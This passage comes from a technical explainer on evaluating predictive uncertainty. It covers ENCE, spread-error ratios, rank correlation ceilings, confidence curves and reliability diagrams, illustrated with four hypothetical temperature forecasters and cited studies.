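Dividing by the stated value accounts for errors being naturally larger where uncertainty is larger. It also makes the score penalize understating uncertainty more than overstating it by the same factor. If a model's stated standard deviations are half the correct values, its ENCE is 100%, but if they are double, its ENCE is 50%. Overstating uncertainty can never push the score above 100%, while understating it can raise the score without limit.

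Forecaster A shows why ENCE needs a companion. Her score is zero, the same as C's, but her uncertainties give no warning of a rough day. Levi and colleagues therefore also report the coefficient of variation of the stated standard deviations, which is their own standard deviation divided by their mean. For $T$ cases with mean stated value $\bar\sigma$,

$$c_v = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2} .$$

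The table gives both numbers for a long record, along with the ratio of RMV to RMSE over all days together.

| Forecaster | Points on the plot (stated, observed) | ENCE | Coefficient of variation | Overall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2.24, 2.24) | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| B | (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 3) | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | (1, 1) and (3, 3) | 0% | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | (1, 2.24) and (3, 2.24) | 75% | 0.5 | 1 |

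A high coefficient of variation, which Levi and colleagues call ideal, is desirable only if the real uncertainty differs between cases. If every day were equally hard to forecast, the correct value would be zero. D's coefficient is as high as C's even though D's stated uncertainty varies at random, so the coefficient is informative only for models that already have a low ENCE.

Some papers use the name ENCE for a different calculation. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) compares the squares of RMV and RMSE instead of their values. That formula raises B's score from 100% to 300% and about doubles the scores for small gaps, so readers should check the formula before comparing scores from different papers.

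### The spread-error ratio

Weather forecasters often use a simpler summary that needs no bins. They divide the average spread of the ensemble by the RMSE of the ensemble mean, with a correction for the number of members. If $s^2$ is the variance of the $M$ members around their mean, computed with $M-1$ in the denominator, the spread-error ratio is

$$\sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\;\frac{\sqrt{\text{average } s^2}}{\mathrm{RMSE}} .$$

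The correction follows from assuming a perfect ensemble, in which the members and the outcome are independent draws from the same distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The outcome varies around the distribution's mean with variance $\sigma^2$, and the mean of $M$ members varies around it with variance $\sigma^2/M$. The squared error of the ensemble mean therefore averages $\sigma^2(1+1/M)$, while $s^2$ averages $\sigma^2$.

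Without the correction, a perfect five-member ensemble would have a ratio of 0.91 and look slightly overconfident. Dividing by $M$ instead of $M-1$ in the variance would reduce the ratio further, to 0.82. Leutbecher advises applying the correction to ensembles of 20 members or fewer, and considers the effect negligible for most purposes with 50. When each network predicts only a mean, the scatter of their predictions leaves out the noise, and the correction doesn't add it back.

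A ratio below 1 can mean that the ensemble is overconfident or that it is biased, as Rozet, Ohana and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Latent Space*, a study of neural networks that imitate physics simulations. Bias lowers the ratio because the mean squared error is the variance of the errors plus the square of their average. If forecasts are 1 degree too warm on average, their errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the ensemble correctly states that standard deviation, the RMSE is 2.24 degrees and the ratio is 0.89. Widening the ensemble by 12% would bring the ratio to 1 but leave the forecasts too warm, whereas subtracting 1 degree from them would remove the bias and also bring the ratio to 1. Estimating the bias separately for each location prevents a warm bias in one place from cancelling a cold bias in another.

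Errors in the observations also lower the ratio. If a forecast of the true temperature has a typical error of 1 degree and the thermometer does too, the RMSE against the thermometer is 1.41 degrees. A correct ensemble then has a ratio of 0.71 unless the analyst first subtracts the variance of the observation error from the mean squared error.

A ratio of 1 is necessary for a reliable ensemble but far from sufficient. In the table, D's ratio is 1 because he overstates his uncertainty on some days and understates it on others, and the two balance. D's fault can be detected without bins by dividing each error by its own stated standard deviation to get a z-score. The squared z-scores should average 1. They do for C, but for D they average 2.78, mainly because of the rough days on which he states a standard deviation of 1. When Pernot shuffled the uncertainties in a simulated data set, the average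 stated variance still matched the average squared error to within 2%, but the variance of the z-scores was 53.8. Forecaster A passes even the z-score test, because her calm and rough days balance exactly.

*Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) describes a fault that the ratio does not detect, even when the forecasts have no overall bias. In an invented example, temperatures vary around their long-run average with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, but each ensemble member varies with a standard deviation of 5. The members have a correlation of 0.70 with each other and 0.65 with the outcome. In a large ensemble, the spread and the RMSE are then both 2.74 degrees, so the ratio is 1. But the ensemble exaggerates departures from the long-run average. When its mean is 4 degrees above that average, the outcome is only about 3 degrees above it on average.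 Scaling the forecast departures down to match would reduce the RMSE to 2.52 degrees.

The stated uncertainty in this example matches the typical error only because the errors are larger than they need to be. Dirkson and Buehner recommend checking separately whether the members have the same long-run mean as the outcomes, whether they have the same long-run variance, and whether they are as strongly correlated with the outcome as with each other. They warn that weather centres often tune their ensembles using the ratio alone, which can improve the ratio while making forecasts worse.

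### Why a perfect model has a positive ENCE

The RMSE of a finite bin differs from the true typical error by chance. ENCE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance differences above and below the diagonal add up instead of cancelling. With $k$ independent normal errors per bin, the relative gap of a perfect model has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{2k}$. The average absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so

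$$\mathrm{ENCE}_{\text{perfect}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2k}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi k}} .$$

This is about 8% with 50 cases per bin and 4% with 200.

For a fixed data set, more bins mean fewer cases in each, and the ENCE of a perfectly calibrated model grows with the square root of the number of bins. *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (Pernot, 2023) demonstrates this with simulations, in which a perfectly calibrated model with 5,000 cases in 36 bins had an ENCE of about 5%. By the same calculation, a model whose uncertainties are all 5% too large would have an ENCE of about 6%, which is hard to distinguish from 5%. The number of bins matters much less when the miscalibration is large. If every standard deviation is 25% too large, the gaps nearly all have the same sign, and the ENCE stays close to 20% for any reasonable number of bins.

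Pernot concludes that scores are comparable only if the binning is identical. The number of cases must also match, because the chance component depends on how many fall in each bin. To separate real miscalibration from chance, he proposes computing ENCE with different numbers of bins, plotting the scores against the square root of the number of bins, and extending the fitted line back to zero. The fit has to leave out the smallest numbers of bins, where the scores often depart from the line. A perfectly calibrated model's line should start at zero, within its margin of error. For the molecular energies above, the model's developers had reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins. Pernot's line started at about 2%, which suggests that a small but real calibration error remained.

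Another option is to simulate errors from the stated standard deviations, compute the ENCE of each simulated data set, and check whether the observed ENCE is unusually high. Pernot notes that the result depends on the assumed shape of the error distribution.

These problems are well known, but fixed bins remain common. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which tests models that interpret optical pulse measurements, mentions that the score depends on the number of bins and is sensitive to outliers. It uses 15 bins throughout for consistency. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) defines ENCE for continuous distributions, without bins. This gives the score a clear theoretical definition, but estimating it from a finite sample still requires pooling similar cases.

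Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) compared ENCE with other measures in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*. They generated perfectly calibrated predictions, distorted them in known ways, and checked which scores got worse. ENCE was among the most dependable, although results were unstable on the smallest data sets. This is consistent with Pernot, because they compared scores before and after distorting the same data, so the chance component was similar in both, whereas a single ENCE from one data set has no such baseline.

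### Heavy tails and tied values

One large error can dominate the RMSE of a whole bin. Suppose a bin has 50 cases and a correct standard deviation of 1, and 49 of the errors have an RMSE of 1. If the last error is 10, the bin's RMSE rises to 1.73. In a plot with 15 bins, this one case adds about 5 percentage points to the ENCE.

Such errors are common in some fields. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, tested average calibration on nine published data sets of chemical and material properties. One test compared RMV with RMSE, and the other checked whether the squared z-scores averaged 1. The two tests gave opposite results on five of the nine data sets and agreed on only 14 of 33 in a later collection. A few very large stated uncertainties explained much of the disagreement, since they inflate the RMV but have little effect on the z-scores.

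Sorting cases into bins by stated uncertainty confines the extreme uncertainties to the last few bins, but extreme errors can still appear in any bin. Error bars don't fully solve this problem. In Pernot's simulations of perfectly calibrated data with very heavy tails, resampled 95% intervals contained the correct value only about 65% of the time, because most samples had too few extreme errors to show how much the average could vary. Leaving out the largest errors is risky, since they may be the failures that matter to users. Plotting the data with and without them shows how much the conclusion depends on them.

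Binning also becomes arbitrary if many cases share the same stated uncertainty. This often happens after isotonic regression, a recalibration method that replaces the uncertainties with the values of a rising step function, so that all cases on the same step get the same uncertainty. In *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (Pernot, 2023), the 13,885 molecules have only 138 distinct uncertainties, and the largest tied group contains about 1,500 cases. With 50 bins of about 278 cases each, that group has to be split across at least five bins, and the order of the rows in the file may decide which bin each case goes into.

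Pernot found that the ENCE with 50 bins was 6.3% in the original order, and that random reordering usually changed it by less than half a percentage point. But when he sorted tied cases by the size of their errors, it rose to 33%. In about 8% of the random orders, the line fitted to ENCE was consistent with perfect calibration, although in the original order it was not. Keeping tied groups whole avoids the problem but makes the bins unequal.

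### Grouping cases by what was known beforehand

The jump to 33% came from using the errors to form the groups. The same problem arises without ties. Forecaster C states the correct standard deviation of 1 degree on every calm day. If an analyst splits those days by whether the error was larger or smaller than 1 degree, the RMSE is 1.59 in the large-error group and 0.54 in the small-error group. C then looks overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, even though the errors differ only by chance.

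Grouping by the outcome causes a subtler version of this problem. The ideal forecaster of Gneiting and colleagues knows each day's mean and correctly states a standard deviation of 1. An outcome close to 3 typically reflects both a high mean and a large positive deviation from it, so the forecasts for those days are 1.5 too low on average, with an RMSE of 1.66. On days when the outcome is close to zero, the RMSE is 0.71. Someone who checked only the most extreme outcomes would wrongly conclude that the ideal forecaster understates the uncertainty of extreme events.

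Leutbecher's rule for weather forecasts prevents both mistakes by requiring that groups not depend on any observation made later than those used to start the forecast. An analyst interested in storms can select days when the model predicted a storm, or when pressure was already falling, but not days when a storm occurred.

The predicted value is known beforehand, so grouping by it is legitimate. But Pernot warns that the results can be hard to interpret because predictions are often correlated with their errors. The highest predictions may be high partly because they overestimate the true values. This raises the RMSE in the top group even if the stated uncertainty correctly describes the random part of the error. Checking each group's average error as well as its RMSE helps to distinguish this bias from a misstated uncertainty.

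### Consistency and adaptivity

Pernot uses "consistency" for calibration among cases with the same stated uncertainty, and "adaptivity" for calibration among cases with the same input features. With $z = (y-\mu)/\sigma$ for the scaled error and $x$ for a feature, the two requirements are

$$\mathbb{E}\left[z^2 \mid \sigma\right] = 1 \ \text{ for every } \sigma \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[z^2 \mid x\right] = 1 \ \text{ for every } x .$$

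The error-versus-uncertainty plot tests only consistency. Forecaster A passes that test but fails a test of adaptivity with weather type as the feature, because she overstates her uncertainty on calm days and understates it on rough ones.

The molecular energies show the same problem in a trained model. Over all 13,885 molecules, the squared z-scores averaged 0.96. Pernot then sorted the molecules into 100 bins in several ways and counted how many bins had a 95% interval that contained 1, as about 95 should for a perfect model. Sorting by stated uncertainty gave 86, which he considers acceptable though not perfect, but sorting by molecular mass gave only 60. For many molecules lighter than 120 atomic mass units, the squared z-scores averaged around 0.5, which means that the stated uncertainties were about 1.4 times too large. Uncertainties that looked almost right on the usual plot would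 therefore have misled a chemist who worked mainly with light molecules.

In principle, adaptivity is a stronger requirement than consistency. For most models the inputs determine the stated uncertainty, so a model that was calibrated for every complete set of inputs would also be consistent. But no data set is large enough to test every combination of inputs, and passing a test on one or two features guarantees neither adaptivity nor consistency. If D worked in two cities with the same climate, he would pass a test that grouped his forecasts by city and still fail the error-versus-uncertainty plot.

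The choice of features therefore matters, and it depends on who will use the forecasts. Forecast horizon is one feature, so comparing stated uncertainty with RMSE at each horizon tests adaptivity. Region, season and time of day are natural choices for weather, and mass or composition for molecules. For images or text, where no single input is meaningful, Pernot suggests grouping cases by the model's internal representation of them. He also considered random groups, but a random group is unlikely to isolate the cases where a model fails, and if it does, it does not show what those cases have in common.

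## Testing whether uncertainty ranks the errors

A laboratory with 10,000 predicted values may be able to afford to measure only 100 of them. To pick the predictions most likely to be wrong, it needs only the order of the stated uncertainties, so doubling every standard deviation would not change the list. Two common tests, the correlation between stated uncertainty and absolute error and the confidence curve, also do not depend on scale. The confidence curve plots the error that remains as an analyst removes the most uncertain predictions step by step. Analysts often compare the results of these tests with a perfect score that no real forecaster could reach.

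### Why a perfect forecaster has a modest correlation

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. The analyst ranks the cases by stated uncertainty and again by absolute error, then computes the correlation between the two sets of ranks. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes a coefficient of 1 as perfect agreement and treats higher values as better.

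But a correct model should not score close to 1, as Pernot notes, because errors are often small even when the stated uncertainty is large. If we pick one calm day and one rough day from forecaster C's record, the error is larger on the calm day about one time in five, even though C states the correct standard deviation for both days.

For normal errors, we can calculate the ordinary correlation exactly. Write each absolute error as $\sigma|z|$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable independent of $\sigma$. The average of $|z|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. Let the stated standard deviations have mean $\bar\sigma$ and coefficient of variation $c$, so that their variance is $c^2\bar\sigma^2$. The covariance between $\sigma$ and the absolute error is then $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,c^2\bar\sigma^2$, and the variance of the absolute error is $\bar\sigma^2(1+c^2-2/\pi)$. Dividing the covariance by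 the two standard deviations gives

$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}\;c}{\sqrt{1+c^2-2/\pi}} .$$

| Coefficient of variation $c$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of a perfect forecaster | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Forecaster C has a coefficient of variation of 0.5, so her correlation is only 0.51, and her rank correlation happens to be the same. B states half the right uncertainty every day and has the same correlation as C, because halving all the values changes neither $c$ nor their order. D's correlation is zero. A always states the same value, so her correlation is undefined.

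Weather forecasters have known about this ceiling for decades, and Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, trace it to work by Houtekamer in 1993. They measure how much ensemble spread varies by the standard deviation of its logarithm, which is typically between 0.3 and 0.5 for real forecasts. By the formula above, a perfect large ensemble would then have a correlation between about 0.36 and 0.53. A small ensemble would do worse because its spread is a noisy estimate. The ceiling also depends on the shape of the error distribution, and falls to 0.71 for Laplace-distributed errors.

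The correlation therefore depends on the weather as well as on the quality of the ensemble. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, studied operational forecasts from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction and found that regional differences in the relationship between spread and skill were related to regional differences in how much the spread varied from day to day. Two equally reliable ensembles can thus have different correlations in different climates. *Assessing the ensemble spread error relationship* calls this perhaps the most fatal limitation of the correlation, but suggests that the variability of the spread is itself useful for judging whether an ensemble is worth running.

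The ceiling applies only to single errors. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) drew one normal error at each of many levels of uncertainty and got a rank correlation of 0.55. When they averaged 100 errors at each level, the correlation rose to 0.99. Some studies report high values for this reason. For example, *Optimal Transport Dropout for Structured Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between predictive standard deviation and mean error, where each mean covers many points within one test case.

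### A reference value for the correlation

Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same rank correlation coefficient if they don't know what value correct uncertainties would give. Rasmussen and colleagues cite one group of chemists who took coefficients between 0.2 and 0.65 as evidence that their uncertainties were a useful proxy for error, and another who took 0.52 as a reason not to rely on the ranking. When the highest uncertainty is three times the lowest, which Rasmussen and colleagues consider realistic for chemical data, even correct uncertainties give a coefficient of only 0.31.

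They propose simulating the reference coefficient. The analyst draws an error for each case from a normal distribution with the stated standard deviation, computes the rank correlation, and repeats this about 1,000 times. The average is the coefficient to expect if the model's uncertainties are right.

Rasmussen and colleagues applied this to predictions of logP, a measure of how a molecule divides between an oily solvent and water. For nine models of one type, the observed coefficients were between 0.10 and 0.14 and the simulated ones between 0.18 and 0.21. The stated uncertainties varied more than the typical errors did. The ranking was still somewhat informative. In the model with the most training data, the coefficient was only 0.14, but the typical error in the most uncertain group was almost twice that in the least uncertain group.

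A higher coefficient does not always mean better uncertainties. Rasmussen and colleagues derived two sets of uncertainties for the same neural network, and so for the same errors. The first set had an observed coefficient of 0.17 and a simulated one of 0.24, while the second had 0.23 and 0.13. The first set did better on the error-versus-uncertainty plot, despite its lower observed coefficient. The second set's values covered too narrow a range, which understated the differences between easy and hard molecules and lowered the simulated coefficient. When the researchers refitted those uncertainties over a wider range, the simulated coefficient rose to 0.24 and the observed one stayed at 0.23.

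### Building a confidence curve

A confidence curve shows how much error an analyst would avoid by setting aside the most uncertain predictions. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) describes how to construct one, under the name "sparsification plot". The analyst sorts the test cases from most to least uncertain, removes a small share from the top of the list (2% in the paper's example), and computes the RMSE of the rest. Repeating this until few cases are left gives a curve of remaining error against the share removed. The curve falls if the uncertainties are informative and stays roughly flat if they are unrelated to the errors.

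Most published plots include a second curve, the oracle, drawn by removing the cases with the largest actual errors first. The area between the two curves is called the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE), and lower values are supposed to be better. Nemani and colleagues also describe the area between the real curve and the flat line for removal in random order, which measures how much the uncertainties help compared with having none.

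The AUSE depends on the size of the errors as well as the ranking. *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) points out that a more accurate model can have a lower AUSE even if its uncertainties are no better correlated with its errors. *Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* (2026) therefore divides the AUSE by the value for a random order when comparing conditions. The result is 0 for the oracle's order and 1 for a random one.

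On that scale forecaster C, whose uncertainties are exactly right, scores about 0.46. Removing half of her days takes out all the rough ones and reduces the RMSE from 2.24 to 1.00 degrees. Her curve then stays flat, because she cannot tell which calm days will have the larger errors. The oracle ranks days by their actual errors, so it reaches 0.59 degrees with half the days removed and 0.28 with three quarters removed.

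### Replacing the oracle with simulated errors

Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, objects to the oracle for two reasons. The oracle assumes that the size of each error equals its stated uncertainty, or at least that the two rank in the same order, which is very unlikely for random errors. It is also computed from the errors alone, so it contains no information about whether the stated uncertainties are the right size.

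His replacement works like the simulated correlation. For each case, the analyst draws an artificial error from a distribution with the stated standard deviation, then builds the confidence curve for these errors. The analyst repeats this several hundred times. The average curve is the reference, and the middle 95% of the simulated curves form a band around it. If the uncertainties are correct, the real curve should stay mostly within the band.

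The table compares the real curves of the four forecasters with their simulated references.

| Forecaster | Real RMSE, all days | Real RMSE, half removed | Simulated RMSE, all days | Simulated RMSE, half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| B | 2.24 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| C | 2.24 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| D | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 1.00 |

B and C have identical real curves, but B's is twice as high as her reference, which shows that she is overconfident. D's real curve starts at the right height but doesn't fall. A's uncertainties don't rank her errors at all, yet her real curve matches her reference, just as her ENCE was perfect.

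Pernot recommends building the curve from the RMSE rather than the mean absolute error, because the average RMSE reference is practically the same whatever the shape of the error distribution, although the band is wider for heavy-tailed errors. He also advises against dividing the curve by its starting value, a common practice that would make B's curve match her reference.

One of his examples uses 2,040 predictions of how impurities diffuse through materials. The z-scores initially had a variance of 0.5, so the stated uncertainties were about 1.4 times too large. The group that published the data then recalibrated the uncertainties, which brought the variance to 0.96. The confidence curve was no closer to the oracle, however, because recalibration mostly preserved the order of the larger uncertainties. The AUSE therefore would not have revealed the improvement in calibration.

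The comparison with the simulated reference did show it. Pernot adds up the absolute gaps between the real curve and the reference over 100 steps, and compares the total with the limit that correct uncertainties would exceed only 5% of the time. The total fell from 9.5 (limit 1.1) to 1.5 (limit 0.91), and the remaining mismatch was among the smaller uncertainties. Dividing all the original uncertainties by the square root of 2 instead brought the total to 0.77, below the limit of 0.83. Dividing by a constant cannot change the order of the cases, so the distance to the oracle stayed the same.

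### Plots of error above a confidence threshold

A related plot has a confidence threshold on the horizontal axis instead of the share of cases removed. For a classifier, confidence is usually the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. The analyst keeps the predictions at or above each threshold and plots their accuracy or error rate. For a model that predicts numbers, the analyst keeps the cases whose stated standard deviation is below each limit and plots their RMSE.

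This change of axis makes the plot depend on the scale of the uncertainties again. If a classifier is calibrated, its accuracy among predictions with at least 90% confidence must be at least 90%, because that accuracy equals their average confidence. Similarly, if a forecaster is calibrated, the cases with a predicted uncertainty of at most 0.5 degrees should have an RMSE of at most 0.5 degrees. Forecaster B's calm days fall within that limit, but their RMSE is 1 degree.

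Passing is weak evidence, however, because accurate answers given with high confidence can offset overconfidence in the rest. Suppose half of a classifier's answers have 70% confidence and are right 60% of the time, while the other half have 95% confidence and are right 95% of the time. Its accuracy at a threshold of 70% is 77.5%, so it passes. Comparing two models at the same threshold is also risky, because the more overconfident one usually keeps more cases. According to Nemani and colleagues, some studies of numerical predictions define confidence as the percentage of test cases with a larger variance. The threshold then depends only on how the variances rank, so the plot again ignores their scale.

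Another version, called a risk-coverage curve, plots the error rate against the share of questions the model answers. That share is the "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of prediction intervals. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) reports the area under this curve and the average gap between confidence and accuracy for a question-answering system. Recalibration cut the gap from 0.325 to 0.164 but barely changed the area, which went from 0.079 to 0.076. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) found the same pattern in several classifiers and concludes that the area is inadequate for judging confidences that people will read as probabilities.

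Recalibration can change the order, though. A common method for classifiers divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. With more than two classes, this can reorder the cases, because the top probability also depends on how many other classes are plausible. Wolf, Balaji and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling of neural network calibration measures*, tried a range of temperatures on a network that labels every pixel in road-traffic images. Calibration error was lowest at a temperature of 0.4. The AUSE was lowest at 1.8 when they sorted pixels by top probability, and at 0.9 when they sorted by entropy, which takes all the class probabilities into account. Choosing the temperature that gave the best ranking would therefore have worsened this network's calibration.

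### When the order is enough

Triage uses only the order of the uncertainties, so it doesn't matter there that these tests ignore scale, though that is a fair objection to using them as evidence of calibration. If a clinic has a specialist review the 10% of cases its model is least sure about, B and C would select the same cases. Pernot considers a steadily falling confidence curve sufficient for active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines which cases to label next, whatever the calibration. In his example, two models of the uncertainty in predicted reaction rates had identical confidence curves, although one produced intervals up to eight times too wide and the other no more than twice too wide. He considers both suitable for choosing what to check.

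For such uses, the height of the curve at the share of cases a person can review is more informative than the total area, which also covers shares nobody would choose. A clinic that reviews 10% of cases needs to know the remaining error at 10%. A chemist who screens thousands of molecules and keeps only the few most certain candidates needs to know the error at the other end of the curve, where almost all the molecules have been removed.

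The scale of the stated uncertainty matters when a rule depends on its amount. If a forecasting office sends a senior colleague every forecast with a stated standard deviation above 2 degrees, all of C's rough days qualify, but none of B's do, because she never states more than 1.5. Sending a fixed share of forecasts, starting with the most uncertain, avoids this problem, but the colleague then reviews as many in a quiet week as in a stormy one. Good ranking can also give false reassurance about scale. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (Gallant and Wilson, 2026) studied river forecasts whose order was close to the oracle's but whose errors were two to four times the stated spread.

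### The right-hand end of the plot

In confidence curves and threshold plots, points further to the right use fewer cases. In Pernot's simulated data set of 1,000 cases, the last point uses 10. For normal errors, the standard error of the RMSE is about 2% with 1,000 cases and 22% with 10, so the band around the simulated reference widens sharply towards the right.

Neighbouring points also share most of their cases, which can make chance look like a trend. Suppose the last 100 cases all have a correct standard deviation of 1, one has an error of 3, and the others have an RMSE of 1. While the large error remains, the RMSE rises from 1.04 with all 100 cases to 1.18 with 20 and 1.34 with 10. It drops back to 1 when the analyst removes that case. Among 100 normal errors there is about a one-in-four chance of at least one that large, so a model with correct uncertainties can look least reliable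 where it is most confident.

Accuracy plots have the same weakness. If 20 predictions remain above a threshold of 95% and two are wrong, the accuracy is 90%. But a classifier that is right 95% of the time would get two or more wrong in about a quarter of such samples.

A jagged or rising line at the right-hand end therefore counts as a failure only if it goes outside an error band that allows for the number of cases left. Printing that number along the axis would also help readers. Cutting off the right-hand end is unwise because some irregularities there are real. In a set of 3,836 predictions for perovskites, a family of crystals, Pernot found a curve that dropped to zero before the end. It did so because a group of cases had errors of at most 0.00000001, far smaller than their stated uncertainties of about 0.01. The developers' 15-bin plot of error against uncertainty had not revealed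 these cases.

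## Reading reliability diagrams: coverage, accuracy and what averages hide

Reliability diagrams test whether events a model calls 90% likely happen about nine times in ten, which the order of its uncertainties cannot show. They plot how often something happened against the probability the model gave it. Besides the error-versus-uncertainty plot, two diagrams go by this name. One shows a classifier's accuracy at each level of confidence, and the other shows the share of outcomes that fall within the stated quantiles or intervals of a numerical forecast.

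### Accuracy against confidence

A classifier picks an answer from a list and assigns a probability that it is right. Among answers with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) check this in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* by dividing the confidence scale into bins of equal width and plotting the share of correct answers in each. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, while an overconfident one's fall below it because it is right less often than its confidence implies. On the error-versus-uncertainty plot, overconfidence puts the points above the diagonal, so readers need to check the axes first.

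Guo and colleagues compared an older five-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on the same images. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They argue that this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all its training cases correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident.

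The usual summary of the diagram is the expected calibration error, or ECE. If $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in bin $b$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\right| .$$

An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 5 percentage points on average. ENCE, a similar score for standard deviations, averages relative gaps and gives every bin the same weight. Neither score shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because both use absolute values.

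### Observed against nominal coverage

Numerical forecasts are rarely exactly right, so *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) checks quantiles instead of counting correct predictions. For each level $p$, it plots the share of outcomes at or below the model's $p$-quantile against $p$. If the model is calibrated, the curve follows the diagonal, with 10% of outcomes at or below the 10% quantiles and 90% at or below the 90% quantiles.

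The same plot can use central intervals, which leave out equal probability on each side. The table shows both versions for forecaster B, who always states half the correct standard deviation.

| Nominal level | Outcomes below B's quantile | Outcomes inside B's central interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 5% |
| 25% | 37% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 26% |
| 75% | 63% | 43% |
| 90% | 74% | 59% |

B is overconfident throughout, since her low quantiles are too high and her high quantiles are too low. On an interval plot, her curve is below the diagonal at every level. On a quantile plot, it is above the diagonal on the left, crosses it at 50%, and is below it on the right. Someone who mistook the quantile plot for an interval plot would think B was underconfident at low levels and overconfident only at high ones.

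The quantile version distinguishes bias from overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster states the right standard deviation but her forecasts are one standard deviation too high. Then 26% of outcomes fall below her 5% quantile, 84% below her median and 99.6% below her 95% quantile, so the whole curve is above the diagonal. Her 90% intervals contain 74% of outcomes. An unbiased forecaster who stated about two thirds of the correct standard deviation would have the same coverage, so the coverage of this interval alone can't distinguish the two faults.

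### The histogram of outcome ranks

Weather forecasters often plot the same information as a histogram of where the outcome falls among the ensemble's members. With nine members, there are ten possible places: below them all, between two neighbours, or above them all. If the members and the outcome are independent draws from the same distribution, every place is equally likely, so the histogram is flat over many forecasts.

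For a model that outputs a full distribution, the counterpart of the rank is the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. If $F$ is the predictive cumulative distribution and $y$ the outcome, the PIT value is $F(y)$. PIT values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

An overconfident model produces a U-shaped histogram, because too many outcomes fall at the extremes of its distributions. For B, 26% of PIT values are in the lowest tenth of the range, 26% are in the highest, and only 5% are in each of the two middle tenths. Underconfidence produces a hump in the middle, and bias concentrates values at one end. The quantile curve of Kuleshov and colleagues is the running total of this histogram.

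### How correct coverage can hide faults

Each of these coverage plots pools all the forecasts, which can hide faults. Forecaster A states a standard deviation of 2.24 degrees every day, although the correct value is 1 on calm days and 3 on rough ones. Her 90% intervals contain nearly 100% of outcomes on calm days and 78% on rough days. Overall they contain 89%, which looks almost perfect. Pooling forecasts for different horizons can hide faults in the same way.

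The rest of A's curve does show a problem, because her 50% intervals contain 63% of outcomes. Her errors over all days combine many small ones with a few large ones, and no single normal distribution has that shape. Testing several levels is therefore better than testing one, but it doesn't solve the averaging problem.

Kuleshov and colleagues recalibrate a model by adjusting its probabilities to match the observed frequencies. For example, if only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the 95% quantile, they relabel it as the 80% quantile. With enough data, this corrects the pooled coverage at every level. A's 50% and 90% intervals would then contain exactly 50% and 90% of outcomes overall, but the 90% intervals would still contain nearly every outcome on calm days and 80% on rough days.

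Levi and colleagues argue that this is a flaw in the definition of calibration, since almost any uncertainties, even random ones, can pass after recalibration. They support this with simulations and a mathematical example.

In the example, every outcome $y$ comes from a standard normal distribution. The forecaster draws another standard normal number $z$, unrelated to $y$, and issues a Cauchy distribution centred on zero with scale $|z|$. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of a Cauchy with scale 1, the PIT value is

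$$F\!\left(\frac{y}{|z|}\right).$$

Because $y$ is symmetric around zero, $y/|z|$ has the same distribution as $y/z$. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables has a Cauchy distribution with scale 1, which is the distribution $F$ describes. The PIT values are therefore uniform, and coverage is correct at every level.

Yet the widths of the intervals are random. The correct 90% interval is always ±1.64, while the forecaster's interval is narrower than ±0.8 in about one case in ten and wider than ±10 in about one in ten. A Cauchy distribution has no standard deviation, but Levi and colleagues note that a similar example exists with normal forecasts, which needs an unfamiliar distribution for the scale.

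### Sharpness subject to calibration

Kuleshov and colleagues proposed reporting sharpness as well as calibration, and measured it by the average predictive variance. This follows the principle of Gneiting and colleagues that a forecaster should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. By that standard, the random Cauchy forecaster is worse than one that states the correct distribution, because its 90% intervals are on average about three times as wide.

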